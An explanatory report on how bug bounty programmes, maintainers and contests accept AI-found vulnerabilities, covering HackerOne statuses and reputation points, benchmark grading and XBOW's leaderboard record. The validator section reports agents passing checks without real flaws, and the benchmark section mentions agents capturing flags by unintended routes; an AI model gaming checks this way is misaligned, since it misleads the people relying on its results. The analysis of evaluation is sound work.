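# Accepted bug reports and competition scores as outside tests of AI vulnerability discovery

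## What does it mean for an outsider to accept an AI system's finding?

AI vulnerability discovery is the use of AI systems to search software for security flaws. Most of these systems are built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. Developers connect the model to programming tools so that it can read code, run programs and try out inputs. A system of this kind that works through a task over many steps is called an agent.

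Companies and laboratories regularly announce what their agents have found. Outside readers can seldom verify these findings themselves, but they can check whether someone else accepted them. A company may have paid for the report, the program's maintainers may have changed their code because of it, or a contest may have awarded points. Each kind of acceptance rests on different evidence, so it matters who accepted the finding and what information they had.

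### From discovery to fix

In a hypothetical case, a clinic's website has a form where patients log in and look up their own records. An AI system testing the site sends a request that the form's programmer did not foresee, and the page returns another patient's record.

The form has a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software that someone could use to break a security rule, for example by reading data they aren't allowed to see. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a guidance page from a long-standing centre for handling such reports, includes breaches of an "explicit or implicit security policy", so the flaw counts even if the clinic has no document saying that patients may not read one another's files. The flaw is also a zero-day, because the clinic did not know about it when the AI system found it. An exploit is a working input or program that uses a vulnerability to gain something for an attacker,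 beyond crashing the software. Here it might be a program that collects every patient's records.

Somebody now has to report the flaw to the clinic. If the clinic runs a bug bounty programme, a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid vulnerability reports, the finder may earn money. If it runs only a vulnerability disclosure programme (VDP), it takes the report and pays nothing. Either way, someone has to do triage, the first check of whether a report is real, in scope and new, and how severe the flaw is. The software company GitLab publishes its routine for reports sent through HackerOne, a platform that passes reports from outside researchers to the organisations concerned. Under GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, staff review the validation already done by HackerOne's triage team and can reproduce the flaw in a separate test space. They filter out reports that are out of scope, that describe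 an intended feature, or that are duplicates, meaning somebody else has already reported the flaw. The remaining reports get a severity score and go into the engineers' queue.

The clinic's engineers then change the form, and someone resends the old request to check that it fails. If the form belongs to a product that other clinics also run, the flaw may receive a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. An entry requires fairly little proof. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require a body that assigns entries to have "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists. The body should agree when the supplier says that one does, and should lean towards assigning an entry when the decision is unclear. The NVD, the vulnerability database of the US standards agency NIST, describes a stricter condition, under which the vendor or maintainer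 must acknowledge the harm to security and confirm the vulnerability. Neither condition requires anyone to have carried out an attack.

An accepted finding is one that a judge outside the AI developer's team has confirmed as valid. The term means little unless we know who the judge was and what status they gave the finding. In the clinic's case, the person who did the triage, the engineers who changed the form and the body that assigned the CVE all accepted the finding, but not all in the same sense.

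### How laboratories decide

In a laboratory study, the researchers both set the task and mark it. The simplest way to mark it is with a flag, a secret string that they place where only a successful attack should reach it. In *Cybench* (2024), a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, an agent scores when it submits the correct answer or when the flag appears in its output.

Other researchers ask agents to reproduce a known flaw. In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave agents a written description of an old vulnerability and the code from before its repair, and asked for an input that triggers the flaw. Scoring was automatic, and an input passed only if it crashed the unrepaired version but not the repaired one. They detected crashes with sanitizers, which are built into a test version of a program and report memory errors and similar faults as they happen. The 1,507 flaws came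 from a Google fuzzing service, which finds bugs by running programs on very many generated inputs and watching for failures.

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tested for more than crashes. The researchers rebuilt web applications with 40 critical flaws from the CVE catalogue in a sealed test environment, and counted an attack as successful if it reached any of eight preset goals, such as reading a secret database table or making the site stop responding. The flaws in the setting they call "zero-day" are public knowledge, but the agent's instructions don't describe them.

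When a flaw is new, no repaired version exists for comparison, so the researchers rely on their own check. CyberGym reports 34 zero-days found by its agents. At the time of writing, the flaws had received four CVEs, and maintainers had patched ten. Slow correspondence may well explain much of the difference, but only the CVEs and patches depended on people other than the researchers.

Laboratory scoring can also go wrong, because an agent may capture the flag by a route the researchers didn't intend. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, therefore treat a captured flag as "necessary but not sufficient". They have a second AI agent read the record of the run and decide whether the first one used the intended vulnerability. *CyberBinGym* (2026) also combines the flag with an audit of the run, and scores triggering a flaw separately from exploiting it. Lee and Brumley (2026),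 in *ExploitBench*, object to AI judges because the verdict depends on which model does the judging. They use fixed tests instead, several of which use random values that change with every attempt, so that an agent cannot pass by printing an answer it has seen before.

CVE-Bench shows how much grading matters. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), later auditors found problems with the validity of the benchmark's original grading, and version 2.0 introduced corrections. The best score in the original study was 13 per cent, and by February 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had reached 90 per cent on version 1.0. The rise surely reflects a real gain in ability, but the 90 per cent figure needs the caveat that it comes from the uncorrected version.

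### Why ask an outsider?

Benchmarks also saturate. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes a comparison of two leading models in which scores on many benchmarks were close to the maximum, making a large difference in the ability to develop exploits hard to see. Harder benchmarks have since revealed the difference, so saturation is a recurring problem but not a reason to abandon laboratory tests. The better reasons for using outside tests are that the bugs are previously unknown, the software is in real use, and the judge has no stake in the AI's success.

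The start-up XBOW, which sells an automated penetration tester (a system that attacks a customer's software, with permission, to find its weak points), went through these stages in order. According to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, its engineers began with flag challenges, some from other providers and some their own, and found the results encouraging but the tasks still "artificial exercises". They moved on to open-source programs, whose source code the system could read. Then they entered it on HackerOne to test live company systems without seeing their internals, because there the companies themselves act as "the ultimate judges".

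A model tested on known bugs may have read about them during training, a problem that testing on unknown bugs avoids. Wang and colleagues looked for this effect in the CyberGym results and found no strong sign of it. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest for systems that find and repair flaws, were still concerned enough to write most of their test flaws by hand.

The judge may also have a stake in the result. A company that sells an AI system wants it to look good, while the clinic gains nothing by praising it. Academic studies are not always independent of AI companies either. ExploitGym has co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, who commented on the design, arranged access to their models and helped run some of the experiments, although the academic authors developed the design and methods.

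A judge with no stake in the AI's success can still have other reasons to accept or reject a finding. The owner of a bounty programme pays for the reports it accepts, and so has a reason to accept fewer. An open-source maintainer may find it quicker to change one line than to argue about whether an attacker could exploit the bug. Because these pressures have opposite effects on acceptance, a bounty programme's acceptance rate and an open-source project's count of fixes are not directly comparable.

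### The three kinds of judge

The programme owner is the organisation whose system has the flaw. Its staff, or a triage service acting on its behalf, read the report and try to reproduce what it describes. HackerOne's *Report States* defines a "triaged" report as one that has passed validation and describes a live, reproducible vulnerability. The owner decides whether it has to act by weighing the programme's scope and its own tolerance for risk, and it may close a true report without acting on it.

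A maintainer judges a bug report by looking at the code. When Google's Big Sleep team reported a bug in SQLite, a widely used database engine, in October 2024, the developers fixed it the same day. Google Project Zero published an input that makes the program crash and an explanation of the cause. That is enough for a maintainer to see that the code does something it should not and to repair it, without working out what an attacker might have gained.

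The contest scorer is a set of published rules that software largely applies. The US defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 for cyber reasoning systems (CRSs), which find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. To show that it had found a flaw, a system submitted a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input that makes the program fail reproducibly under the organisers' test. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) write in *SoK*, a study of the contest, that a PoV "only proves the bug exists". DARPA (2025) announced that both planted and real flaws would count, and in the final most were planted. Because the organisers know where the planted flaws are, they can count the ones a system missed. Neither a clinic nor the SQLite developers can do that, because nobody knows how many flaws their software still contains.

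### Five claims of increasing strength

Lee and Brumley call exploitation "a ladder". Theirs has 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice, all inside V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. A ladder with fewer steps is enough to compare outside judges, but it must also cover whether anyone regards the fault as a new security flaw and whether an attack would succeed against a system that someone is defending, neither of which their benchmark includes.

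1. The program misbehaves on this input. The clinic's form shows the wrong record, or a database engine crashes.
2. The fault is a real and new security flaw. It breaks a security rule, and nobody has reported it before. Under the CVE Program's rules, behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability, so some crashes never get past rung 1.
3. The flaw can be exploited. An expert may argue this from the code without having done it.
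4. A working exploit exists, and someone has run it with success, if only on a test machine.
5. Someone used the exploit to reach a goal in a defended live system.

The distance between the rungs varies with the flaw. In the clinic's case, the first four nearly coincide because the request that reveals the fault also returns a stranger's record. With memory errors, a crash can be far from a working exploit. Lee and Brumley gave eight publicly available models known flaws in V8, with the fixes as a guide. The models regularly produced crashes, but only one ran arbitrary code, and on only one of the 41 flaws. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, did so on 18. A crash alone is therefore poor evidence of rung 4, and how poor depends on both the AI system and the flaw.

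Rung 5 needs separate evidence even when the exploits work. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on simulated networks that did not penalize the model for actions that would set off security alerts. The institute therefore said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

An acceptance usually covers rungs 1 and 2. A programme owner who marks a report as triaged vouches for both, and with a web flaw like the clinic's, the demonstration may also amount to a small exploit. A maintainer's fix is firm evidence for rung 1, and it supports rung 2 if the maintainer treats the bug as a security matter rather than an ordinary defect. Google Project Zero called the SQLite bug "likely exploitable", but that is a claim at rung 3, and it came from the finder. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a machine-checked PoV settles rung 1 but only part of rung 2, because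 a planted flaw is real by construction and new only to the contestants. The CVE Program does not allow entries for flaws built in for research or teaching. None of the three judges ordinarily tests rung 5. Bounty programmes come nearest because the systems are live, but the reporter only has to show the owner the problem, not achieve an attacker's goal.

Whether the AI system worked alone is a separate question that arises with every kind of outside test. A person may have chosen the target, supplied a hint, thrown out the bad results or finished the exploit by hand. An outsider receives the same report whether the system worked unattended for an hour or an engineer steered it for a week. Autonomous exploitation means that an AI system finds a way in and uses it to reach an attacker's goal, with no human doing or steering the steps. A claim of autonomous exploitation therefore needs evidence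 about what people did as well as about the exploit. Laboratories can provide this evidence more easily because they can record the whole run. Among the outside tests, the contest provides the best evidence of autonomy. Zhang and colleagues report that the systems in its final ran for around 143 hours with no human help, whereas the Big Sleep team had picked SQLite as the target and sorted through its recent code changes before the agent began.

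## How do bug bounty programmes judge a report, and what does HackerOne's ranking count?

On HackerOne, a bug bounty programme judges a report by giving it a status. Each status adds or subtracts points, which determine the finder's place in the rankings. An AI company that advertises a high place is therefore reporting the sum of many judgements by different organisations under different policies.

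### From submission to status

Suppose the AI system's developers report the clinic's flaw through HackerOne. The report starts as "new". If the clinic pays for HackerOne's triage service, an AI agent usually examines it within 5 to 15 minutes, according to HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works*. The agent may ask the finder for more information, pass the report to HackerOne's staff or, in clear cases, close it.

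A human analyst then checks the reports that remain. HackerOne says that its team reproduces every report before passing it on. For a valid report, the analyst writes a summary and sets the status to "pending program review" or "triaged", depending on the programme's arrangements. Under "pending program review", the programme's own team still has to review the report and may change its status and severity. GitLab's employees, for instance, set "triaged" themselves after their own review. A programme that doesn't buy HackerOne's service does all the checking itself. "Triaged" can therefore mean that one or two organisations checked the flaw. After the repair, the finder may be asked to test it, and the report ends as "resolved".

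The finder supplies most of the evidence. In its guide to triage, HackerOne (2025) asks for step-by-step instructions for reproducing the flaw, a working demonstration and an account of what an attacker would gain. One of its analysts warns in the guide that a report without that account will probably be marked "informative" or "not applicable". HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* also gives the "not applicable" status to reports that are speculative, that nobody can reproduce or that rely on a video alone.

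The points in this table come from HackerOne's *Reputation*.

| Status | Meaning | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Triaged or resolved | The flaw is valid; "resolved" means the owner has dealt with it | +7 |
| Duplicate | Somebody reported the flaw earlier, or the owner already knew of it | +2, 0 or −5 |
| Informative | The information is valid but requires no action | 0 |
| Not applicable | The report shows no reproducible flaw and no security consequence | −5 |
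| Spam | The report describes no legitimate flaw, or is abusive or incomprehensible | −10 |

A duplicate earns two points if the original report is later resolved, and nothing if the original was already resolved when the duplicate came in. The reporter loses five points if the original was already public or turned out to be not applicable. HackerOne awards the seven points for a valid report at triage and takes them back if the report closes as anything other than resolved. The ranking therefore includes points for flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and perhaps for a few reports that will later lose them.

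"Informative" is the hardest status to interpret. HackerOne notes that programmes often use it for reports outside their scope and for "accepted risk", where the owner agrees that the problem exists but decides not to fix it.

### Who decides how severe a flaw is?

The finder proposes a severity, from none to critical, either by judgement or with CVSS, an industry-standard calculator. According to HackerOne's *Severity*, the programme chooses the method. HackerOne's analyst, where there is one, suggests a rating and a payment, but the programme's owner decides the amount. GitHub, which hosts software projects, does not use CVSS to set payments. At least two of its security engineers must agree on the severity and the amount, as GitHub's *How is the bounty reward determined?* explains.

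HackerOne tries to make ratings more uniform through its *Detailed Platform Standards*. Under these standards, a flaw like the clinic's should count as critical if it gives an outsider direct access over the internet to many users' sensitive personal details, whatever rating the calculator gives. But programmes can opt out, so two companies may rate the same flaw differently. Finders have a reason to overstate severity, and HackerOne treats repeatedly inflating ratings as misconduct.

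### How the points add up

A valid report earns seven points whether the flaw is trivial or critical. Severity affects the total only through money. HackerOne adds a bonus that depends on how the payment compares with the programme's usual ones, measured in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the payments spread around their mean:

- 50 points if the payment is at least one standard deviation above the mean;
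- 25 points if it is above the mean by less than that;
- 15 points if it is at the mean or no more than one standard deviation below it;
- 10 points if it is lower still.

If a programme pays $1,000 on average with a standard deviation of $600, a payment of $1,600 earns the top bonus and one of $700 earns 15 points. A less generous programme might give the top bonus for $200. (A programme's first ten bounties all earn the lowest bonus until HackerOne recalculates them.)

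Mira and Tom are hypothetical finders. Mira has 40 resolved medium-severity reports, each with a payment that earns the 15-point bonus. Tom has ten resolved critical reports, each with the top bonus.

- Mira: 40 × (7 + 15) = 880 points
- Tom: 10 × (7 + 50) = 570 points

Every account starts with 100 points, so the ranking shows 980 against 670. Mira would have overtaken Tom with her 26th report.

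HackerOne publishes two averages that help tell such finders apart. HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* defines Signal as the average number of status points per report, on a scale from −10 to 7, and Impact as the average bonus per bounty, from 0 to 50. Each requires more than three closed reports or bounties. Mira and Tom both have a perfect Signal of 7, but her Impact is 15 and his is 50. HackerOne added the two measures because, according to its *Expanding Reputation*, reputation had "occasionally obscured quality over quantity".

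Now suppose Mira also sent 60 reports that programmes closed as not applicable. She loses 300 points but still leads Tom by 580 to 570, not counting the starting points. Her Signal falls to (280 − 300) ÷ 100, or −0.2, which is too low for some programmes. Node.js, an open-source project, asks for a Signal of at least 1.0 from anyone with a record on the platform. HackerOne would probably have intervened well before this point, since it limits submissions when a finder's reputation drops and gives a final warning for a first offence of mass low-quality reporting.

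If those 60 reports had closed as informative, however, Mira would have lost nothing, because HackerOne deducts no reputation for informative reports and leaves them out of Signal. An AI system could therefore submit many true but unimportant reports without any of the published scores showing it. To judge a system's precision, we would need to know how many reports it submitted and how each one was closed.

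An older version of HackerOne's *90 Day Leaderboard* combined the measures by multiplying a finder's reputation by their percentile ranks for Signal and Impact. If Tom and Mira had equal Signal, he would pass her under that formula when her Impact percentile was less than about 65 per cent of his.

Many medium reports can outscore fewer critical ones under other scoring systems too. HackenProof's *Points Guide* gives 30 points for a resolved medium report and 100 for a critical one, so Mira would lead Tom on that platform by 1,200 to 1,000 before any points for bounties. Google's *0x0A Leaderboard* ranks finders by total money earned, so Tom could lead there if critical flaws paid more than four times as much as medium ones.

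### Paid and unpaid programmes

Unpaid programmes make up a large part of HackerOne. *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by pwnkit, the maker of an AI testing tool, counted 590 programmes visible to pwnkit's account in May 2026. Of these, 298 were unpaid vulnerability disclosure programmes (VDPs) and 292 were paid programmes.

A report to a VDP cannot earn a bounty bonus. It does seem to earn the status points, since HackerOne keeps a reputation leaderboard for VDPs. Reports to Essential VDPs are an exception and earn nothing. At seven points each, 82 minor reports to unpaid programmes would be enough to pass Tom. Impact does not help here because HackerOne calculates it only from programmes that pay.

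A company that pays $5,000 for a report gives some evidence that it thinks the flaw matters. The owner of a VDP commits only staff time, so its acceptance is weaker evidence of importance, though it may be equally good evidence that the flaw exists. A total that combines reports from both kinds of programme should show how many came from each.

### Which leaderboard?

"First on HackerOne" could refer to dozens of different lists. HackerOne's *Leaderboards* describes views for paid programmes, VDPs or both, and separate rankings by country, type of flaw and type of system. One list counts only high and critical reports, and another includes only finders whose first valid report came within the past 90 days. Finders appear in a country's ranking only if they have selected that country in their profile. HackerOne has also long let visitors filter by quarter, year or all time. A short period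 favours the finders who have been most active recently, because earlier work isn't counted.

For years, HackerOne ranked individuals and organisations together. After XBOW reached the top of the US leaderboard, people in the industry objected to comparing a company's tool with a single person's work. HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins conceded the point in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, saying of XBOW that "it's a company, it's not just one person". HackerOne began to list individuals separately from what its *Hacking in the Age of AI* calls "AI-powered collectives".

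HackerOne's leaderboard now separates individuals from businesses. Under its *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026), companies and people working on a company's behalf must identify themselves and carry a label. A person who works alone and sets up a company only to receive bounties doesn't count as a business. The leaderboard shows individuals by default, and visitors can switch to businesses or to everyone together.

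This division separates accounts by who runs them, not by how much AI they use. HackerOne's *Researcher Business Accounts* confirms that AI agents have no separate registration. A person whose agent works unsupervised is therefore ranked with individuals, and a consultancy is ranked with businesses even if its staff do everything by hand.

Outsiders can seldom read the reports behind a rank. Every report starts out confidential. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, a resolved report can become public within 30 days if neither side objects, but only if the programme has kept the default setting. Reports closed as informative, duplicate or not applicable need at least both sides' agreement to become public, so the public record probably shows a finder's successes more fully than their failures. Some programmes are private, and participants are not allowed to reveal even that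 the programme exists.

### Where the finder has to stop

Programme owners want to learn about flaws without being attacked. HackerOne's Code of Conduct therefore bars finders from exploiting a flaw "beyond what is necessary to show impact", for example by copying out a database, unless the owner has agreed. Finders who come across a password may not use it to reach more of the system. HackerOne's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* tells them to report it first and then ask whether they may continue. The platform standards require finders to stop testing as soon as a flaw exposes sensitive personal information.

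Individual companies set similar limits. In *Product Cybersecurity Vulnerability Reporting*, the railway-equipment maker Wabtec instructs finders who gain access to a system or to user data to "stop at point of recognition and report. Do not dive deeper". Microsoft prohibits using other people's credentials, "including those that were leaked publicly", and testing its customers' systems without explicit permission.

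In the clinic's case, the finder is allowed to show that the form returns one stranger's record, which may be enough for rung 4. The finder is not allowed to collect all the records, move from the website into the clinic's internal network, or see how long it takes for anyone to notice. Where such a rule applies, a valid report is not evidence either way about whether the AI system could do these things, because even a far more capable system would have had to stop at the same place.

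HackerOne tells programmes to judge a report that combines several flaws by their overall effect, so one acceptance may cover more than one step of an attack. Owners can also permit more extensive testing. GitHub's *Rules of Engagement*, for example, sets no limit on attempts to overload a copy of its server product that the finder runs. But an attack on the finder's own copy meets no defenders, so it adds no evidence at rung 5.

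HackerOne also restricts autonomy. Its Code of Conduct does not allow "hackbots", its word for AI systems that hunt for bugs, to operate fully on their own, and a human expert must confirm each finding before it goes to a programme.

### Why programmes refuse real flaws and accept minor ones

A programme's scope lists the systems and kinds of flaw that its owner wants reported. The owner may refuse a report of anything else, even if the flaw is real. GitLab pays no bounty for an out-of-scope report, but its staff may still open an internal task to deal with the problem. A report can therefore lead to a repair without counting as accepted.

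Almost all programmes exclude some kinds of flaw. HackerOne's list, *Core Ineligible Findings*, includes attacks that need physical access to a device, flaws that depend on unlikely behaviour by the user, and missing safety measures that nobody has shown to matter. Programmes close such reports as invalid unless the finder demonstrates a clear security impact. The list also covers flaws that would need hazardous testing, such as overloading a site. An agent could score in CVE-Bench by making a website stop responding, which HackerOne's rules forbid anyone to try without explicit permission.

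Programmes disagree more about flaws in third-party code, which most websites contain. GitHub sends finders to the component's maintainers but may make exceptions for flaws that substantially affect its own systems, according to its *Ineligible submissions*. The University of Nebraska, which publishes a similar list, makes an exception if its own misconfiguration is the cause. HackerOne takes a broader view in its standards, arguing that a company chose the component and should pay if the report was of value to it. But HackerOne requires finders to report a zero-day in a component to the component's owner first, so an AI system that finds a serious flaw in a widely used library can't simply report it to every company that runs the library and collect points from each.

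Repeated findings also count for less. If a small web application has the same weakness in seven places and one repair would fix them all, HackerOne's standard is to pay in full for the first three reports and perhaps add a single bonus for the rest.

Programmes also accept minor findings for practical reasons. Owners pay for reports that are useful to them, even if the problem was easy to find. Under HackerOne's standards, a report about a known flaw in someone else's component deserves a reward if it prompted the company to install the fix ahead of schedule. HackerOne went further in a policy for its own systems, which includes a rule from 2020. It promised to mark a report as resolved, without a bounty, if the report led to a useful change even though the problem was "not a vulnerability". The market for small findings may be narrowing. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, says in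 Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne’s CEO* that programmes now pay less, or nothing, for low-severity issues. Lower payments reduce the bonus, but each of these reports still earns seven points as long as programmes keep marking them as resolved.

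## What did XBOW's first place on HackerOne show?

XBOW's penetration tester reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard in June 2025. By then XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports, and programmes had marked 433 of them as triaged or resolved. This is good evidence that an AI system, with people checking its reports before submission, could find many real flaws in live company systems. It is much weaker evidence that the system could match the best human bug hunters, because XBOW reached first place mainly by submitting many reports, and apparently by finding kinds of flaw that software can easily confirm.

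According to The Star's *One of the best hackers in the US is an AI bot* (2025), HackerOne's Michiel Prins said no company's AI product had led this list before. TechSpot reported that XBOW's reputation score was nearly 25 per cent higher than its closest human competitor's.

### From benchmarks to live programmes

In Sequoia Capital's *XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor*, an investor's podcast, de Moor recalled that XBOW's system initially scored 75 per cent on well-known challenges. He suspected that the answers were in the underlying model's training data, so his team wrote 104 new challenges. The system scored 85 per cent on these, and the team gave the same challenges to five professional testers.

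The best of the five, Federico Muttis, solved as many challenges as XBOW. XBOW's account, *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester*, gives the human testers' time as 40 hours and the system's as 28 minutes. On the hardest challenges, Muttis came first and XBOW second. The company wrote the challenges and published the result, so this was not an outside test, but the human testers and the system attempted the same challenges.

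The team next targeted real programs on Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a New York University (NYU) professor who works at XBOW, describes the work in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (2025). The team listed about 25 million repositories, ranked them by how likely each was to hold a realistic web application, and attacked the most promising. By August 2025 it had reported 174 flaws and received 22 CVEs, and about 650 further issues had not yet been reported. Dolan-Gavitt found tracking down the maintainers the hardest step to automate. In one case, the maintainers had not replied after 90 days.

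XBOW gives two main reasons for moving on to HackerOne. Nico Waisman, XBOW's head of security, points out in *XBOW on HackerOne* (2025) that open-source web applications are usually smaller and simpler than large production systems. People in the field had also asked how the system would perform without access to source code. XBOW also used the records from its HackerOne runs to improve its models. HackerOne programmes have staff whose job is to answer reports, which many open-source projects lack.

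According to Prins in *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, HackerOne admitted its first hackbots only in February 2025, under special rules.

### How the validators work

A system that tests thousands of websites will raise many false alarms unless its checks are extremely accurate. Dolan-Gavitt explains why with a medical example. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test is right 99 per cent of the time. Among a million people, 100 are ill, and the test detects 99 of them. It also gives false alarms for 1 per cent of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999. Only 99 of the 10,098 people who test positive are therefore ill, about 1 per cent.

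Vulnerabilities are rare in the same way. Dolan-Gavitt reports that just asking a language model whether a flaw is real produces very many false positives, and letting the model run commands does not solve the problem. In one of his examples, a quoting mistake caused an agent to read the password file on its own machine, and the agent treated it as the server's.

XBOW's answer is the validator, a separate check that every suspected flaw must pass. One validator deals with cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run a script in the browser of someone visiting a website. It works in four steps:

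1. The agent supplies a web address where, it claims, its script will run.
2. The validator opens the address in an automated browser.
3. It looks for a particular message that the script should produce.
4. It confirms that the message came from the target website and not from some other page.

Ordinary code does all of this, so a persuasive explanation from the agent makes no difference.

The validator requires different evidence for other kinds of flaws. If the agent reports that it can send commands to a website's database, it must supply two requests that should cause delays of different lengths. The validator sends them itself and times the replies. For cache poisoning, where one visitor's request causes a site to store a faulty page and serve it to others, the validator first sends a normal request ten times to record how the site usually responds. It then checks whether a normal request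 also returns the faulty page, and it keeps the test away from the copy that real visitors see.

The most reliable validators use a planted flag, as the laboratory benchmarks do. XBOW could plant flags in the Docker Hub programs because it ran its own copies of them. On HackerOne, it could not plant flags inside other companies' servers, so it had to use checks that need no help from the owner. Dolan-Gavitt acknowledges that some of these checks let through more false positives.

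Agents also found ways to pass these checks without a real flaw. Dolan-Gavitt describes three cases with the script validator. In one, his team had forgotten to restrict the type of address the validator accepted, and an agent supplied an address that produced the message by itself. In another, the team had switched off a browser safeguard, which allowed an agent to rewrite the browser's history.

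A stricter validator misses more real flaws. As proof that an agent can read files on a server, a validator can require one well-known file, which is easier to fake, or a small program that returns any file on request, which some real flaws would not allow. Even a perfect check of what software does can't establish that the behaviour is a mistake, since some home storage devices let users read every file on purpose.

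Dolan-Gavitt says flaws like the clinic's are hard to validate automatically. A program can easily detect that the form returned a patient's record, but not who was entitled to read it. For an automatic check, someone would first have to plant a secret in a second patient's file, which XBOW does by hand when it looks for such flaws. Automatic validation is therefore biased towards flaws with an unmistakable technical symptom.

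Outsiders disagree about how much the validators prove. Prins says they could solve the problem of hallucinated reports and expects all successful hackbots to need something similar. Mayoral-Vilches (2025) argues in *Cybersecurity AI* that they are scripted tests, which reduce false positives but cannot settle unfamiliar cases. He develops a rival tool, but his description fits the examples above.

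XBOW's statements differ slightly on how much a language model may take part in validating findings. *Why LLMs hallucinate vulnerabilities* says that validation must happen outside the model, but the company's leaderboard post says that some validators use one. Dolan-Gavitt also allows that models may eventually become good enough to check their own findings.

### What the status counts show

XBOW published an unusually full breakdown of its reports.

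| Status in June 2025 | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged | 303 |
| New | 33 |
| Pending programme review | 125 |
| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| Total | 1,044 |

The total is about 16 short of the "nearly 1,060" reports that XBOW says it submitted. XBOW does not explain the gap, but it is too small to matter much. The choice of denominator matters far more. Programmes had judged 886 of the reports, and the other 158 were new or pending.

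| Reports counted as successes | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved (130) | All 1,044 | 12% |
| Resolved or triaged (433) | All 1,044 | 41% |
| Resolved or triaged (433) | The 886 judged | 49% |
| Resolved, triaged or duplicate (641) | The 886 judged | 72% |

The 12 per cent rate is the share of XBOW's reports that owners had resolved by one date in June. It understates XBOW's accuracy because it leaves out valid reports of bugs that had not yet been fixed. XBOW says most of the 303 triaged reports went to vulnerability disclosure programmes that acknowledged the problem but did not resolve it.

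The 41 per cent rate is the share of all submissions that programmes had accepted so far. It could still have risen as they worked through the queue. Some of the 125 pending reports may already have passed a check by HackerOne's analysts.

Programmes both believed and wanted 49 per cent of XBOW's judged reports. This share is the fairest measure of how useful the reports were to the people who received them.

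The 72 per cent rate is a better guide to whether the flaws were real because it includes duplicates, which usually describe real flaws that someone else reported first. A few may have duplicated invalid reports. The true figure may well be higher, since "informative" reports can also be correct. XBOW says that many of its informative reports concerned flaws that the programme's policy excluded, such as those in third-party products. If all 209 informative reports were correct, the rate would be 96 per cent. The remaining 36 reports were not applicable, and XBOW's staff apparently closed most of those themselves.

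XBOW's own counts contradict its statement in the same post that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners" and triaged as a real, actionable issue. Owners had not yet decided on 158 reports, and they or XBOW had closed 245 as informative or not applicable.

Perhaps XBOW meant that its own validators had confirmed every report, which is what de Moor told CyberScoop. Dolan-Gavitt similarly wrote on Hacker News, in a thread copied by frontpage, that all the reported vulnerabilities were real and came with executable proof. Another user asked whether programmes had closed 100 per cent of the reports as valid. They hadn't, but a flaw can be real even if the owner doesn't accept it. The outside evidence shows at most that most of the reports described something real.

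We can't tell from XBOW's severity figures how many critical flaws programmes accepted. XBOW says that over the previous 90 days programme owners had classified its submissions as 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. These add up to 885, more than twice the 433 reports that programmes had accepted over the whole campaign. A report can have a severity rating before anyone accepts it, and at least 452 of these ratings must belong to reports that were duplicates, closed without action or still undecided.

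NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* credits XBOW with reporting 285 vulnerabilities. This number doesn't match any count in XBOW's post or Dolan-Gavitt's slides, or any simple sum of those counts. NYU gives no source for it and also describes Dolan-Gavitt as XBOW's leader, although de Moor is the chief executive. XBOW's own counts are therefore better to use.

### Was it a fair contest with human bug hunters?

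XBOW's 433 accepted reports, at seven points each, were worth 3,031 points before any bonus for bounties. Tom, the hypothetical finder who earns 57 points for each critical report, would need 54 such reports to match that. Few people could find and document so many critical flaws in a few months.

Prins told CyberScoop that tools of this kind "excel in volume" but not yet in business impact. He put one of XBOW's scores at about 17. CyberScoop calls this a reputation score, but a number that size fits Impact, the average bonus per bounty. Seventeen is close to the 15-point bonus for an average payment, so the XBOW reports that earned a bounty mostly earned an ordinary one.

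Critics also objected that the flaws were easy to find. Amélie Koran, a security specialist who has worked for Walmart and the US government, described XBOW's record to CyberScoop as "surface material". Casey Ellis, the founder of HackerOne's rival Bugcrowd, said that the flaws found by such tools vary widely in impact but are all relatively easy to test for and confirm with software. HackerOne reported that hackbots did well on flaws with predictable behaviour, while individual people still found most of the high-impact ones.

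It is uncertain how much of XBOW's score came from one kind of flaw, cross-site scripting. *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* (2026), an essay by a former security researcher who is building a company in the same field, puts the share at 90 per cent. The writer got this figure from a friend who had looked at the leaderboard's category rankings. According to Dolan-Gavitt's slides, cross-site scripting made up about 52 per cent of the flaws that XBOW reported from Docker Hub, so a high share is plausible even if 90 per cent is too high.

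Dolan-Gavitt replied that cross-site scripting is very common and that many of XBOW's other findings were critical. De Moor also denied that the findings were superficial and promised to publish more complex examples. The leaderboard post already included one substantial case, a previously unknown flaw in Palo Alto Networks' secure remote-access product, GlobalProtect. The flaw affected more than 2,000 machines. XBOW could publish only what the programmes agreed to, so outsiders had to judge by selected examples.

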